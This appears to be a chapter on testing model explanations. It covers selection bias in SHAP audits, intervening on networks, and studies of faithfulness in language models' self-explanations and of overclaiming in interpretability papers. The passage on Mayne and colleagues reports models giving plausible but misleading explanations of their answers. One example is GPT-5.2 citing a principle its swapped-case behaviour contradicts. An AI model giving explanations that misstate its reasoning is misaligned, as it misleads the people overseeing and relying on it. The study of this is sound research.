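New data is the right test when someone has selected a result for its luck on the old data. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues describe the non-independence error, in which a researcher picks the voxels that correlate best with a task and then reports their average correlation on the same data. The reported figure is too high because the selection favours voxels whose correlation was raised by noise. The same thing happens when someone picks an autoencoder's ten best-scoring features and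 reports their scores on the data used to pick them. Measuring the chosen voxels or features again on new data removes the inflation.

New rows do much less when the analyst has selected a model. Take the earlier model with two features whose correlation is 0.95:

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The true outcome depends equally on both features, plus noise. Suppose a lender wants x₁ to look unimportant and fits this model to separate batches of 100 borrowers. The fitted weight w varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so roughly 10% of batches give a weight of 0.1 or less. The lender tries 20 batches and keeps a model with w = 0.1.

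The lender then calculates SHAP values for 1,000 borrowers not used in training. The average absolute value is about 0.08 for x₁ and 0.72 for x₂. Another 1,000 borrowers would typically change each average by about 3%, while reversing the order would require x₁'s average to rise ninefold relative to x₂'s. The lender can truthfully report that its ranking holds up on new data each time it is checked, but this happens because the model and its weights stay the same.

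If an auditor instead fits the model to 20 new batches, about ten of the new models will rank x₁ first. The chance that all 20 match the lender's ranking is about one in a million.

But retraining has to vary whatever the lender selected. Suppose the auditor has only the lender's chosen batch and retrains on random 80% samples of it. These samples share most of their borrowers, so the weights stay close to 0.1 and fewer than one model in 100 puts x₁ first. Retraining also repeats the lender's choice if the lender picked a type of model or a way of cleaning the data that favours x₂. In such cases, the auditor has to compare the lender's model with accurate models built in other ways, as an explanation histogram does.

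### Changing the inputs or the network

Retraining cannot show whether an explanation describes the model correctly, because a method such as guided backpropagation can produce nearly the same map for every network. To test a claim about what a network computes, researchers have to change the input or the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, they could add a hospital's initials to an X-ray or switch off part of the network.

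Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of why changing the network can be necessary. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part is 1, so on ordinary inputs the output always equals X. A researcher who switches off B sees no change and may conclude that A produces the output. A colleague who switches off A instead may conclude the same about B.

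Three explanations fit the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, or both. Testing more inputs cannot distinguish them, and neither can a preference for simpler explanations, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, which rules out "B alone" because it predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving "both" as the only explanation that fits.

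Here the researchers knew which parts to change. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the changes that would expose them.

### Predicting a model's answers to unseen questions

Language models can explain their answers in words, and researchers can test these explanations by changing the question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

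They gave 18 models questions based on seven datasets. One question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer, then guessed how the first model would answer about another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

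gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79% removes nine of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%. A useless explanation scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. By subject, it ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. The gain for Qwen3-32B was 35.6%, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

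Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. They list the rate of such explanations for ten models, and it ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again. The explanation sounded reasonable, and only the swapped case showed that it was wrong.

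Mayne and colleagues also looked for features that made misleading explanations more likely when changed. When models predicted people's incomes, a difference in education raised the risk by about 40% according to the paper's text and 60% according to its chart. Differences in sex, race and age had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that most errors came from difficulty describing a complicated judgement rather than from attempts to hide social bias.

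An explanation could help the predictor because it is sensible, even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
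| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family than those borrowed from other models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, and the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model they were explaining. Most of the 11.0% to 36.5% gain may therefore reflect reasoning that many models share. The 1.7 to 4.3 point advantage of the models' own explanations is better evidence of faithfulness than the full gain.

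Even so, a developer choosing between two models would do better to compare these gains than to compare how convincing the models' explanations sound. The developer should use questions like those the model will face, since a good average gain on medical records is little evidence of a gain on moral dilemmas.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

Even a well-tested explanation can mislead if its authors describe the result too strongly. Joshi and colleagues estimated how often this happens in research on the internal workings of models. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on a three-step scale:

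| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | Probes, inspecting which features are active | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Switching parts off, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual: what would have happened in this very case | Tests that a part is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

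A claim counted as stronger than its evidence if its wording was at a higher level than its method. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise plural nouns and report that the model "encodes" grammatical number. The method is at level 1 and the wording is at level 3, a gap of two levels. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. Most of these gaps were one level, and 23 were two levels.

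Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims, using levels that people had defined, and people checked part of its work. It ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%. They also had seven language models repeat the classification from fixed instructions, and the share ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. The models' agreement about the wording fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance.

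The scale also conflicts with the checklist at the end of the paper, which is meant to help authors match their claims to their evidence. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only observational evidence, so by that standard the paper about plural nouns has no gap. Since "encodes" is one of the most common words in this field, the 53.5% depends heavily on a definition that the paper applies inconsistently.

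Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are reliable. Some of the papers with gaps reported results that others have replicated. The study is good evidence that the field has no agreed terms for how strong a claim is, but it only weakly supports any particular estimate of how often papers overclaim.

The checklist is still useful because it requires authors to state the quantity they measured, the alternatives they have not ruled out, the settings they varied and the limits of the claim. Under those headings, a lender with only a SHAP chart of one model could write that age ranked below third in this model, on these applicants, and that it has not checked other models of similar accuracy. It could not make the broader claim that age does not affect default.
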